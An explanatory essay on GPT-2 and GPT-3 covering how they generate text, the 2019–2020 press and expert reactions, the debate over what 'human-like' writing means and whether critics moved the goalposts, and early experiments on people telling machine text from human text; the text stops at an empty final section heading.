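# GPT-2, GPT-3 and the moving standard for human-like machine writing

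## GPT-2, GPT-3 and the meanings of human-like writing

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are language models. Such programs are trained to predict the next piece of a text, and they write by doing this repeatedly. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and described its much larger successor, GPT-3, in May 2020. Many accounts say machine-written text began to pass for human with these two systems. Critics and admirers also argue over whether people then changed their standard for calling a machine's writing human-like. Both issues depend on how the programs produce text, what earlier programs could do, and what "human-like" means, since people use the word in several ways.

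### How a language model writes

A language model works with a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments, which researchers call tokens. GPT-2 has 50,257 of them. Given the text so far, the model assigns each token a probability of coming next. As Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, set out, the probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each conditional on everything before it:

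p(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The probabilities come from training. In *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?*, Mitchell (2019) gives the example of a sentence that begins "When it's cold outside, my car has trouble" and has its last word hidden from the model. The model outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the true word, "starting", more probable in that position. After millions of such adjustments, the model becomes good at predicting the hidden words.

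A user supplies an opening, called a prompt. The program picks a token to follow it, adds that token to the text, and predicts again from the longer text. Someone has to choose the rule for picking tokens, and that choice can greatly affect the result. The obvious rule is to look for the most probable continuation. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, tried this with the second-largest version of GPT-2 and a prompt about English-speaking unicorns, and the program got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. When they instead let it draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, it produced gibberish, including the quotation "Lunch, marge."

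Random drawing fails because tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens have tiny probabilities that add up. If they hold 5% of the total probability at each step, a 200-token passage will contain about ten of them, and the model will predict later tokens from text that includes them. The remedy is to exclude the least probable tokens. OpenAI's own GPT-2 samples used only the 40 most probable tokens at each step. Holtzman and colleagues proposed keeping the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. If the leading candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, and the chosen total is 0.9, the program keeps those three and drops the rest, whereas a fixed list of 40 would also keep 37 poor ones. The same model can therefore produce foolish or articulate text depending on the selection rule people choose.

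Because sampling is random, the same prompt gives a different text each time, and a person can run the program repeatedly and show only the best result. If one output in ten is good, a batch of ten will contain at least one good text about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If half are good, the chance is over 99.9%. A reader who sees only the best text cannot tell these two programs apart. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, acknowledged that its samples were hand-chosen and that a good one took "a few tries". It reported that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics. Its best-known sample, the unicorn story, was the best of ten attempts.

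Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, measured how much selecting a model's outputs by hand makes its writing seem more human. They gave GPT-2 the first two lines of poems by professional poets and collected several continuations of each. Some judges saw the researchers' favorite continuation, while others saw one drawn at random from the same batch. Each judge compared ten pairs of poems, with a cash reward for spotting the human one. With the random poems, judges got 6.55 pairs right on average, clearly above the 5 expected from guessing. With the hand-picked poems they got 5.37, too close to 5 for the study to rule out guessing. Both conditions used the same model, so the hand-picked poems succeeded partly because of the researchers' selection.

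### Machine text before GPT-2

The simplest writing programs fill gaps in sentences that a person wrote in advance, such as "[Winner] beat [loser] [score] on [day]." Such a template is reliably grammatical, but it can only cover events its author foresaw. If a storm stops the match at 1–1, there is no winner to insert. Within these limits, such methods can do well. News organisations were already publishing automated stories built from sports scores and financial data before GPT-2, and Köbis and Mossink cite a 2014 experiment in which readers found automated news boring but could not necessarily distinguish it from journalists' work. In this narrow genre, readers had difficulty telling machine writing from human writing about five years before GPT-2.

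A Markov chain, in its basic form, chooses each word by looking only at the word before it. Mitchell describes one that colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute used to invent paper titles in the style of the biologist Stuart Kauffman. In the single sentence of Kauffman's that she analyses, "the" occurs five times and "laws" follows it twice, so the program moves from "the" to "laws" with a probability of two in five. By repeating this step, it can produce "The Laws Governing the Capacity to Evolve", a plausible title that Kauffman's sentence does not contain. Longer texts stop making sense within a few words. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, used the same principle to build a sample that begins "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". Almost every neighbouring pair of words in it is ordinary English, but the sample has no overall meaning.

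Recurrent neural networks, which were common in the years before GPT-2, improved on this by keeping a running summary of the text and updating it with each word. But the summary has a fixed size, so it tends to lose early details. An invented example shows the typical result: "My sister opened her bakery in March. The bread sold out by noon. He says the garage has never been busier." Each sentence makes sense on its own, but the third no longer refers to the sister or the bakery.

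Length matters a great deal in all these cases. Victoria Heath, summarising Köbis and Mossink's study for *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), opened with a line from a rudimentary program called the New Age Bullshit Generator: "Science tells us that the essence of nature is empathy." Nobody could confidently rule out a human author from that sentence alone. Earlier programs could not continue for a page on a subject the user chose.

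### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 changed

GPT-2 and GPT-3 both use the transformer design, in which each prediction can draw directly on earlier tokens, up to a maximum length, rather than relying on a single running summary of them. OpenAI initially withheld the full version of GPT-2 and released the model in stages, the last in November 2019.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Announced 14 February 2019; full model released November 2019 | Described May 2020 |
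| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Layers | 48 | 96 |
| Training text | 40 gigabytes, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved | 570 gigabytes of filtered web text, plus books, Wikipedia and a larger set of linked pages |
| Maximum text in view | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |

GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 mostly in scale. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept the GPT-2 design apart from a change to how some layers consult earlier text, and *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes the two as "functionally similar". The added size improved results on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage that people can complete only if they have read the earlier sentences. Radford and colleagues reported 19% accuracy for previous language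 models and 53% for GPT-2, or 63% with a filter that removed unsuitable endings. GPT-3 reached 76%, or 86% when the prompt included worked examples, while people score above 95%.

The other change was that a user could set GPT-3 a new task by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, with no further training. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes this ability as "mostly absent" in GPT-2. Given only the opening sentence of a news story, GPT-3 often continued it as if it were a tweet and added replies. When Brown and colleagues put three earlier news articles in the prompt, followed by a new headline and subtitle, it reliably produced a short article. They also had a program select the outputs for their reading experiments, so that no person could choose the best ones. Hand-picking therefore didn't make GPT-3's results look better, as it did with GPT-2's showcase samples, although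 the researchers still wrote the prompt format and chose the genre.

### Four things "human-like" can mean

In the weakest sense, human-like writing is fluent and coherent, meaning it is grammatical, stays on topic and does not contradict itself. A reader can judge this without comparing the text to human writing. The judgment can change with length, since a program may write a coherent paragraph but not a coherent chapter.

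Machine text is indistinguishable from a person's when readers label both human about equally often. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), fifty readers labelled a model's poems human in 52% of cases and established poets' poems human in 54%, both close to chance. Such a result always depends on who the readers are, how long the texts are and how much the readers know about machine writing.

Writing can also be human-like in the sense of being as good as a person's, which is different from passing for a person's. In an earlier experiment by Köbis and Mossink, judges compared amateur poems with GPT-2 poems that the researchers had selected. The judges identified the human poem 50.2% of the time, which is chance level. Yet across the experiment they preferred the human poem in 57% of comparisons, and the preference held among those who did not know which was which. When OpenAI released the full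 GPT-2, it cited a survey in which readers gave the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. These scores compare two models, so they don't show whether either one matches a human writer.

In the most demanding sense, writing is human-like only if the writer understands what the text says, and the text itself is only indirect evidence of that. Mitchell gave a reduced version of GPT-2 the false statement that vaccines cause autism. After several attempts, she got an articulate passage that repeated the claim, later included the sentence "Vaccines may not cause autism", and ended by citing two real but irrelevant papers. Another run produced the claim that boiling water turns into iced water. Mitchell concluded that GPT-2 had no model of the world. Her examples more firmly support a narrower conclusion, that whatever GPT-2 had learned about vaccines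 and water did not reliably govern what it wrote. Whether they support a stronger conclusion depends on what understanding is, and people who disagree about that will interpret the same passage differently.

One GPT-3 article shows how far the four senses can diverge. Brown and colleagues supplied a headline about the United Methodist Church agreeing to split and a subtitle about opponents of gay marriage forming their own denomination, and GPT-3 wrote the rest. Only 12% of the readers who gave a judgement correctly attributed the article to a machine, the lowest figure for any article in the experiment, so it easily passed for human. It is also fluent, in the even tone of a news digest. It is not coherent on a careful reading, because the new denomination is at first "theologically and socially conservative", but two sentences later the people leaving are those who opposed stricter rules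 against gay clergy. It is poor journalism, with a claim that a tenth of the church left in 1968 to form the Evangelical United Brethren, when the Brethren and the Methodists actually merged that year. The confusion over who is leaving is also evidence that GPT-3 did not understand the story, though not decisive evidence, because human reporters make such mistakes too.

Two people could therefore agree on every fact about this article and still disagree about whether it is human-like.

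### What counts as moving the goalposts

A criterion here is a stated condition that a machine's text must meet to count as human-like, or for the machine to count as intelligent. A person moves the goalposts when they replace a criterion after a machine has met it, to avoid accepting the original conclusion. Showing this requires an earlier statement that the criterion would be enough, a machine that met it as stated, and a later rejection of the conclusion on other grounds.

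Critics move the goalposts only if they earlier said that meeting some standard would be enough, which excludes many apparent cases. Suppose a critic said in 2018 that programs do not write like people because they cannot keep to a subject for a page, then objected in 2020 that they write falsehoods. The two statements are consistent, because the first names one obstacle without promising that removing it would settle the question. The later objection would move the goalposts if the critic had said, "I will call it human-like once it can write a coherent page". Hand-picked samples can also leave it unclear whether a program has met the standard. If it writes a coherent page once in ten attempts, it has not clearly met a demand for coherent pages, so a critic who remains unconvinced may be holding to the original criterion. A critic can also accept that the writing is human-like and then ask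 for something harder without replacing that criterion.

Under this definition, motive doesn't matter. Someone who says openly that their old criterion was bad and adopts a better one has moved the goalposts, and so has someone who quietly changes theirs to avoid conceding. Whether either is at fault is a separate question.

Much of the argument is about what "people" or "the critics" demand, but a group's main demand can change without any member changing theirs. Suppose 60 of 100 commentators ask for coherent paragraphs and 40 ask for understanding. When a new model writes coherent paragraphs, the 60 are satisfied and turn to other subjects, while the 40 go on writing. The main demand in the published debate then shifts from coherence to understanding. Distinguishing this from a real change of criterion requires comparing statements by the same person before and after the new model appeared.

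The two claims can now be stated precisely. The first is that GPT-2 and GPT-3 succeeded, in at least one of the four senses, where earlier programs had failed under comparable conditions, and that the change was abrupt enough to call a dividing line. The automated news of 2014 and the effect of hand-picking both complicate that claim. The second is that people changed their criteria afterwards. Showing this requires dated statements from named individuals, or at least evidence that can distinguish people changing their minds from different people speaking. It also requires a criterion that GPT-2, GPT-3 or a later model met, because changing a criterion before any model has met it does not count as moving the goalposts in this sense.

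## What the press and commentators said in 2019 and 2020

Commentary from 2019 and 2020 can show what criteria people used to judge whether GPT-2 and GPT-3 wrote like humans, and occasionally whether they had held those criteria before the models appeared. Few writers stated their criteria outright, so readers usually have to infer them from the writers' praise and complaints. Some of the loudest arguments of the time were not about human-likeness.

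### The release of GPT-2

OpenAI described GPT-2's samples as close to human quality and coherent over a page or more. It also said that the model repeated itself, changed subject abruptly and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI published only a much smaller version, saying that people might use large language models to mass-produce deceptive, biased or abusive text. It called this decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right.

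OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo, so many reports appeared on the same day. Many headlines presented GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. The Next Web, a technology news site, mocked the alarm and suggested that an accurate headline would have announced a better text generator. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also produce fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. OpenAI's representatives later explained that they were more worried about text generators in general than about GPT-2.

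Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, wrote one of the more careful early accounts a day after the announcement. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) reported that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively, objecting that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to attract publicity. But every layperson he had spoken to was amazed. Howard agreed with the researchers that GPT-2 contained no real algorithmic advance, since it was mainly a larger version of a model OpenAI had published months earlier. He still thought it did something "fundamentally qualitatively different" from what earlier systems had shown.

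Howard's evidence is informal, but it helps explain why the two groups disagreed so sharply, since the researchers were judging the method rather than the text that the laypeople were judging. A researcher who calls a method old has neither denied that its output reads like a person's nor named a criterion that the output would need to meet.

The argument over secrecy continued through 2019 as OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2. The February version had 124 million parameters, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. With the August release, OpenAI cited a survey in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 articles to imitate how a disinformation campaign would work.

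Howard had estimated that reproducing the full model would cost about $100,000 and take another organisation at least a couple of months. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced the model, and two graduate students from Brown University published their own copy that month. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that opinion on the staged release remained divided. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belonged, called it a useful experiment. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, approved of the intention but doubted that the staged release deserved "all the fanfare". When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, but that it could not know of every threat.

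This dispute bears only slightly on whether GPT-2 wrote like a person. A fake review or spam message can do harm without being consistent or well written, so someone could think GPT-2 dangerous and still find its prose unlike a human's. Conversely, The Next Web printed GPT-2's invented report about a stolen train carriage of nuclear material and called it impressive but not terrifying. The charge of publicity-seeking therefore cannot be treated as a refusal to admit that a machine had met a standard for writing.

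### Close readings of GPT-2

The most discussed sample was a story about unicorns. A person wrote the opening, in which a scientist finds a herd of unicorns in a remote Andean valley and discovers that they speak perfect English. GPT-2 continued it as a news report, and OpenAI published the best of the model's ten attempts.

The blogger Sarah Constantin read this story and the other samples twice, once quickly and once carefully. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (Constantin, 2019), she wrote that on the quick reading she would have taken the unicorn story for a real science press release. On the careful reading, she found contradictions and factual errors. The scientist names the animals "Ovid's Unicorn" after their horn, although Ovid was a poet with no connection to horns. The next sentence gives them four horns. Later the story suggests that the creatures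 arose when a human and a unicorn met, which requires a unicorn to exist already. In another sample, a fantasy battle scene, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. A third sample gives the volume of a human brain as about one and a half cubic centimetres.

OpenAI's claim of coherence over a page and Constantin's list of absurdities can both be accurate if "coherence" requires only staying on topic and not consistency as well. The story keeps to its subject and style from beginning to end, which earlier programs could not do, but it contradicts itself within two sentences.

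Constantin concluded that OpenAI had passed the Turing test "against humans on autopilot", meaning readers who are not concentrating. She did not think GPT-2 wrote as well as a person, and noted that OpenAI had not claimed it did. She saw at once that a sample about Spanish history was absurd, but one about video games looked fine to her because the subject bores her and she paid less attention. Some of her acquaintances could find nothing odd in the samples even when she asked them to look for flaws, while a commenter on her post replied that GPT-2 was obviously incoherent in a way he rarely saw online. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that readers in February 2019 already differed widely in how easily they noticed flaws. Critics and admirers may simply have read with different degrees of care.

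Constantin's post also drew on an essay about types of thought that she had published in October 2017, sixteen months before GPT-2. Its hypothesis, as she summarised it in 2019, was that machine learning could do effortless pattern recognition but generally not effortful attention or explicit reasoning. She applied the same distinction to GPT-2, which she thought had style but no reasoning. GPT-2 impressed and alarmed her, but she did not change her criterion.

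For *The Next Word* (Seabrook, 2019), OpenAI gave the full GPT-2 model extra training on *The New Yorker*'s nonfiction since 2007 and some older classics. John Seabrook, a staff writer at the magazine, then gave it the first paragraph of a 1950 profile of Ernest Hemingway. GPT-2's continuation included a tiny cow and a puddle of red gravy in the front yard, but Seabrook noticed neither on first reading. He explained that he had never met a program that wrote so fluently, and he assumed that anyone who could write such sentences would know the size of a cow. His explanation fits Constantin's experience, since fluency in human writing is usually a fair sign that the writer knows ordinary facts.

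Seabrook also sent a sample to Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, who dismissed it as "superficially plausible gobbledygook". Seabrook fed part of Pinker's reply to GPT-2, let the model continue it, and asked people to mark where Pinker stopped. Only David Ferrucci, who had led the development of IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, succeeded. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, was among those who failed. A reader who follows the argument can see the join. Pinker has just explained that speaking turns a meaning into words, but GPT-2's text abruptly criticizes "this perspective" and then cites a learning scientist who does not exist.

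This was a striking demonstration but a loose experiment. Finding the point where one author takes over from another is harder than judging a whole passage, and Seabrook does not say how many people he asked or how far off they were. The demonstration also did not address Pinker's objection that real language expresses ideas, so that a speaker begins with a meaning and an intention and ends with words. A program could fool every reader without doing this. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, held nearly the opposite view. He told Seabrook that a system that predicts the next word well enough "ought to understand", because good enough prediction would require it. Pinker and Sutskever disagreed about whether a writer's understanding depends on what it can predict or on how its words come about, so they could have disagreed even if they had judged every sentence GPT-2 wrote the same way.

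Seabrook's own standard fell between these two. He thought GPT-2 had mastered grammar and usage, and found the experience sickening. But he thought it couldn't sustain a thought or reason about causes, and that it was completely incapable of writing a long, structured narrative, "at least for now".

Mitchell called GPT-2's output "astoundingly humanlike" but did not treat that as a sign of understanding, partly because crude chatbots had already passed various forms of the Turing test. She looked instead to Winograd schemas, short questions that researchers had devised to require common sense. Each asks what a pronoun refers to, such as whether "they" means the lions or the zebras in "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators". GPT-2 answered about 70% of nearly 300 such questions correctly, well above the earlier record, while people score above 90%. But some of the questions contained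 giveaways. For example, the words "lions" and "predators" often appear near each other in ordinary text. When researchers at the Allen Institute tested GPT-2 on a new set of schemas that avoided such giveaways, it scored only 51%, about what guessing would produce.

GPT-2 had done well on the test but had not reached the human score, and the objection to the test came with an experiment that could have turned out the other way. Both facts make the objection less evasive than its timing might suggest. Mitchell also risked being wrong when she raised the possibility that larger networks with more data might one day converse fluently without understanding anything, and wrote that she would bet against it. Later success in conversation would count against her forecast, but it would not oblige her to credit the machine with understanding, because she had separated the two in 2019, before any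 such success.

### The slow start of GPT-3

GPT-3 attracted much less notice at first. Gwern (2020), a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, observed in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that OpenAI had released the GPT-3 paper with no blog post or media campaign, and that researchers showed remarkably little interest. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalled a consensus that the paper was disappointing. Critics saw only moderate gains in test scores from a model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2.

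Interest grew once OpenAI gave a limited number of people access to GPT-3 and they began posting what it wrote. By late August, hundreds of media outlets had covered it, as Marcus and Davis (2020) noted in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. Gwern thought nothing in the scores on standard benchmarks would have led anyone to expect such funny and inventive text. The early sceptics and the later enthusiasts were therefore often judging different evidence. Someone who was unimpressed by the scores in May but impressed by a poem in July had learned something new about GPT-3, and need not have changed their standard.

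Gwern also accused AI researchers of an early version of moving the standard, writing that they "do not learn from any falsified predictions". He said he was surprised too, because he had expected the benefits of size to tail off. But his accusation was about forecasts of progress, and making a wrong forecast is different from abandoning a criterion. A researcher who predicted that larger models would stop improving was wrong in 2020, but that prediction was not a promise to call anything human-like.

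### A blog and a newspaper column

In two episodes in the summer of 2020, readers seemed to mistake GPT-3's writing for a person's. Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, had no access to the model, so he asked a doctoral student to run his requests. Porr wrote a headline and introduction, picked the best of several continuations, and posted the result with very little editing under the name Adolos. The post, "Feeling unproductive? Maybe you should stop overthinking", reached first place on Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers. It received nearly 200 upvotes and more than 70 comments, according to TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020). The blog gained 60 subscribers and about 26,000 views, in one week according to TechTalks and in two according to MultiLingual's *The GPT-3 AI Language Model Might Be on Your Newsfeed*.

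The implied criterion is that writing passes for human if people read it and do not object. This is a realistic test, because nobody had warned the readers or asked them to judge. But the votes are poor evidence about GPT-3's prose. Hacker News shows its users a headline, which Porr wrote himself, and users may vote because the topic interests them or because they want to discuss it. The genre also helped, since advice on productivity contains few facts that a reader could check. Most of the 26,000 visitors left no sign of whether they had read closely or what they thought. By 1 September, Porr (2020), in *Nothing but Words*, was opening a post by promising that he had written it himself, "not GPT-3". Amodei had told Seabrook a year earlier that a piece of writing was no longer proof that a human was involved, and this was now true of posts on Porr's blog.

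On 8 September 2020 *The Guardian* published "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" An editor's note at the end of the column described how it was made, and The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) set out the process in detail. People wrote the introduction and told GPT-3 to write about 500 words in simple language on why humans have nothing to fear from AI. GPT-3 produced eight essays, and the editors combined what they considered the best parts. *The Guardian* defended the result, saying it could have run any one of the essays whole and that the column took less time to edit than many human ones.

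Daniel Leufer, a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, answered that it would have been interesting to see the eight original essays. The science writer Martin Robbins compared the method to pasting together lines from spam emails and claiming that the spammers had written *Hamlet*. Both objected to the column as evidence. Futurism observed that individual paragraphs were often coherent, but the coherence of the whole column could have come from the editors. Publishing the eight essays would have let readers check.

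Albert Cahn, a lawyer who ran a privacy group in New York, raised a different objection in his *Guardian* article *A human wrote this article. You shouldn't be scared of GPT-3*. He argued that authorship consists in choosing an argument, a perspective, a goal and a format, and that people had made all of those choices. They had also discarded nearly 90% of what GPT-3 produced. He saw GPT-3 as a successor to the spellchecker, with no will or thoughts of its own. Publishing the original outputs would have resolved Leufer's complaint but not Cahn's, which was about who had made the decisions. Even a flawless column would have failed his criterion if a person had assigned its topic and conclusion. By the same criterion, a speechwriter working to a detailed brief might not count as an author either.

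### Questions designed to catch GPT-3 out

Kevin Lacker, a software engineer with early access to GPT-3, tested it by interviewing it in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (Lacker, 2020). He used OpenAI's standard prompt, which contained five sample questions with sensible answers. GPT-3 did well on everyday questions, such as how many eyes a giraffe has and why a dog might be in a bad mood. Lacker then asked for comparisons that were unlikely to appear on any web page. GPT-3 got four out of five right, but said a pencil was heavier than a toaster. It also answered nonsense questions as if they made sense. It said that his foot had two eyes and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600, and it explained how to "sporgle a morgle". When asked what number comes before a million, it answered nine hundred thousand and ninety-nine.

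Lacker advised anyone judging a Turing test to include some nonsense questions. He also said that ten years earlier he would have taken the conversation about giraffes and dogs for a human's. He would have been judging who was probably answering, which depends on what machines can do at the time, so the remark isn't necessarily an admission that the standard had moved. Sensible answers to such questions were strong evidence of a person in 2010, because no program could give them, but weak evidence by 2020. A judge who wanted to be equally sure then had to ask something harder, and could do so without changing their view of what makes an answer human-like.

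The failures Lacker found also depended partly on his prompt. None of its five examples showed how to respond to a nonsensical question, and GPT-3 tended to continue the pattern it was given. Lacker himself noted that another user, Nick Cammarata, had written a prompt that let the model handle nonsense. The interview therefore showed how GPT-3 behaved with one prompt, and was weaker evidence of what it could do with others.

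Gary Marcus, a psychologist and entrepreneur, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, criticized the same weakness in August. The subtitle of their article described GPT-3 as having "no idea what it's talking about". Their evidence came from 157 tests of common sense, published as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. OpenAI had refused them access, so the researcher Douglas Summers-Stay ran the tests for them. He ran 148 of them at two settings, one that always took the most probable continuation and one that allowed some randomness, which reduced the risk of judging the model by a single unrepresentative output. Their criterion was a reliable grasp of reality, which Marcus had applied before. In *My Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quotes him describing GPT-2 as a sign that researchers should consider investing in different approaches.

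Questions chosen to expose faults can mislead readers who take the failures as a measure of overall ability. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-author Massimo Chiriatti reported in 2020 that GPT-3 had failed tests of mathematics, meaning and ethics, and ridiculed the idea that it was the beginning of general intelligence. *Imitating Imitation*, a reply, objected that their mathematics test targeted a known weakness in calculation. Such a test can confirm the weakness, but bad arithmetic does not make a paragraph read less like a person's, and many competent human writers are bad at arithmetic too.

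### The philosophers' forum

The widest range of criteria appeared in *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, a collection of nine short responses by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues. *Daily Nous*, a news site for philosophers, published it in July 2020. David Chalmers of New York University thought GPT-3 was closer to passing the Turing test than any earlier system, though not necessarily close. He was inclined to credit it with a weak form of intelligence if intelligence was judged by behaviour. He was much less sure that it understood anything, because it never connected its words to perception or action.

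Other contributors used criteria that better prose alone could not meet. Justin Khoo argued that bots speak only as parrots do, because they do not intend to share a thought. Carlos Montemayor's criterion was the joint attention that people give their surroundings when they talk. Amanda Askell, who worked at OpenAI, answered that nobody could say whether GPT-3 understood language until there was a more precise account of understanding and a way to tell which models had it. Regina Rini thought the unrestricted Turing test might hardly matter, because most exchanges with strangers online are brief and practical, and people who get what they came for will not check whether a human supplied it.

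These criteria were all in circulation in the same month, so they cannot be successive retreats by one group. Chalmers, however, suspected that GPT-3 and its successors would "force us to fragment and re-engineer our concepts of understanding", because GPT-3 did many things that would require understanding in a human but lacked the links to the world that humans have. The ordinary concept had never needed to separate those abilities from those links because people have both. Chalmers openly forecast that a standard would change, and gave his reasons, before any machine had met it.

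### Criteria by period

The table shows which criteria these writers named and how well they thought the models met them. The first column includes only earlier positions that commentators recalled in 2019 and 2020. A dash means that none of the pieces discussed here gives a clear example.

| Criterion | Before GPT-2 | After GPT-2 (2019) | After GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | – | Met, for Seabrook | – |
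| Coherence over a page | – | Met in chosen samples, for OpenAI; only on a skim, for Constantin | Often met by paragraphs, for Futurism |
| Factual truth | – | Not met, for Mitchell | Met on much trivia, not on trick questions, for Lacker |
| Reasoning and common sense | Constantin's 2017 essay; Winograd schemas | Not met, for Constantin, Seabrook and Mitchell | Not met, for Marcus and Davis |
| Understanding or intention | – | Not met, for Pinker and Mitchell | Undecided, for Chalmers; not met, for Khoo and Cahn |
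| Passing as human in conversation | Turing's test of 1950 | A poor test, for Mitchell | Closer but not close, for Chalmers |

After 2019, the commentators in the table no longer mention grammar and pay less attention to coherence, but they still discuss reasoning and understanding. People may have abandoned the easier standards once GPT-2 met them, or those who cared about fluency may have been satisfied and stopped writing. The second explanation seems more likely, because most of the people in the last column do not appear in the one before. Where views can be compared across time, as with Constantin, the criterion stayed the same. No one in the table said beforehand that coherent prose would be enough and then took that back after seeing a model produce it.

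This finding is limited because the first column is empty. Before 2019 few people had reason to say what they would conclude from a page of good machine prose, because no program could write one on a subject of the user's choosing. Someone may have held such a criterion without publishing it, then quietly dropped it.

### When the public noticed

Commentators could react to GPT-2 and GPT-3 within days, but the public's dividing line may have come later than 2019 and 2020. The main alternative date is November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use for free.

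The case for 2019 rests on how much coverage GPT-2 received. Mitchell recalled that it was the biggest news in artificial intelligence for several weeks, and Howard's non-expert acquaintances were astonished. In May 2019 a programmer named Adam King launched Talk to Transformer, a website where anyone could type an opening and read a continuation by one of the smaller versions of GPT-2. The Next Web doubted that the coverage had informed anyone, and thought most people would remember only that a company had built a text generator too dangerous to release. People could remember that without having read anything GPT-2 wrote.

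Hundreds of news stories had covered GPT-3 by August 2020, but people who wanted to use it had to join a waiting list, so most who encountered its writing saw examples that somebody else had selected. Fewer people had also heard of it than the number of stories suggests. In a post written after ChatGPT appeared, the editor of Daily Nous recalled that most of the site's readers in July 2020 had not heard of GPT-3 and did not know what a large language model was. Another of the site's posts, *We're Not Ready for the AI on the Horizon*, said only that many readers would by now "at least have heard" of it. If an academic audience interested in the philosophy of mind had not heard of GPT-3, the wider public probably had not either.

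That makes late 2022 the most plausible date for general awareness, but an editor's impression of his readers is weak evidence, especially when recalled after ChatGPT had made the contrast so obvious. A firm answer would need surveys of representative samples in 2019, 2020 and 2023 that asked both whether people had heard of such programs and whether they believed a program could have written a given page. Both questions are needed because someone can know ChatGPT's name and think its writing mechanical, or be fooled by a GPT-2 article without having heard of GPT-2.

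Published commentary cannot replace such surveys. The people who wrote about these models were unusually interested in them, often had early access, and needed an angle that an editor or audience would find worth reading. People who tried Talk to Transformer, found it mildly amusing and forgot about it did not write articles. Commentators occasionally described the reactions of ordinary people, such as Howard's amazed laypeople, Constantin's acquaintances and the people who took Seabrook's test, but each commentator chose whom to ask and which answers to report.

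## Experiments on telling machine text from human text

Commentators who judged GPT-2 and GPT-3 in 2019 and 2020 usually knew that a machine had written what they were reading, and often saw only selected samples. In a detection study, researchers ask people to judge whether unlabeled texts were written by a person or a machine. Three such studies, published between 2019 and 2021, tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 and are the main experimental evidence that machine writing began to pass for human with these models.

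These experiments usually measure accuracy, the share of texts that readers label correctly. When human and machine texts are equally common, guessing gives 50%, the chance level. The baseline depends on the mix of texts. If machines wrote 98 of 100 texts, a person who always answered "machine" would score 98%.

### Readers and GPT-2

In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) tested whether people could tell web text from the output of the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Half of the passages came from each source. Raters judged the first 16 tokens of a passage, then judged it again each time they were shown more, first 32 tokens and eventually 192, or roughly 150 words. The first raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Even with the full passages, they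 were right only about half the time. Over 70% of their "definitely" verdicts were "definitely human".

The researchers then repeated the test with university students, after going through ten examples with them as a group. The students were 71.4% accurate on the full passages, and the best of them scored 85% or more. So people could tell GPT-2's writing from human writing in 2019, although the paid workers had not done so. The ten examples may not be the only reason the students did better, since they probably also differed from the workers in education and motivation. Accuracy rose as the raters saw more of a passage, so scores on 150 words do not reliably predict accuracy on a whole chapter.

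People's accuracy also depended on the rule for picking tokens. It was 64% when GPT-2 picked only from its 40 most probable tokens, as it did for OpenAI's own samples, and 77% when the model used the rule Holtzman and colleagues had proposed, at a setting that allowed more improbable words. A program trained to detect machine text was more accurate on the first kind of sample (88%) than on the second (81%). Limiting the model to so few tokens makes common words too frequent, which software can detect by counting but people rarely notice.

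### GPT-3 and the news quiz

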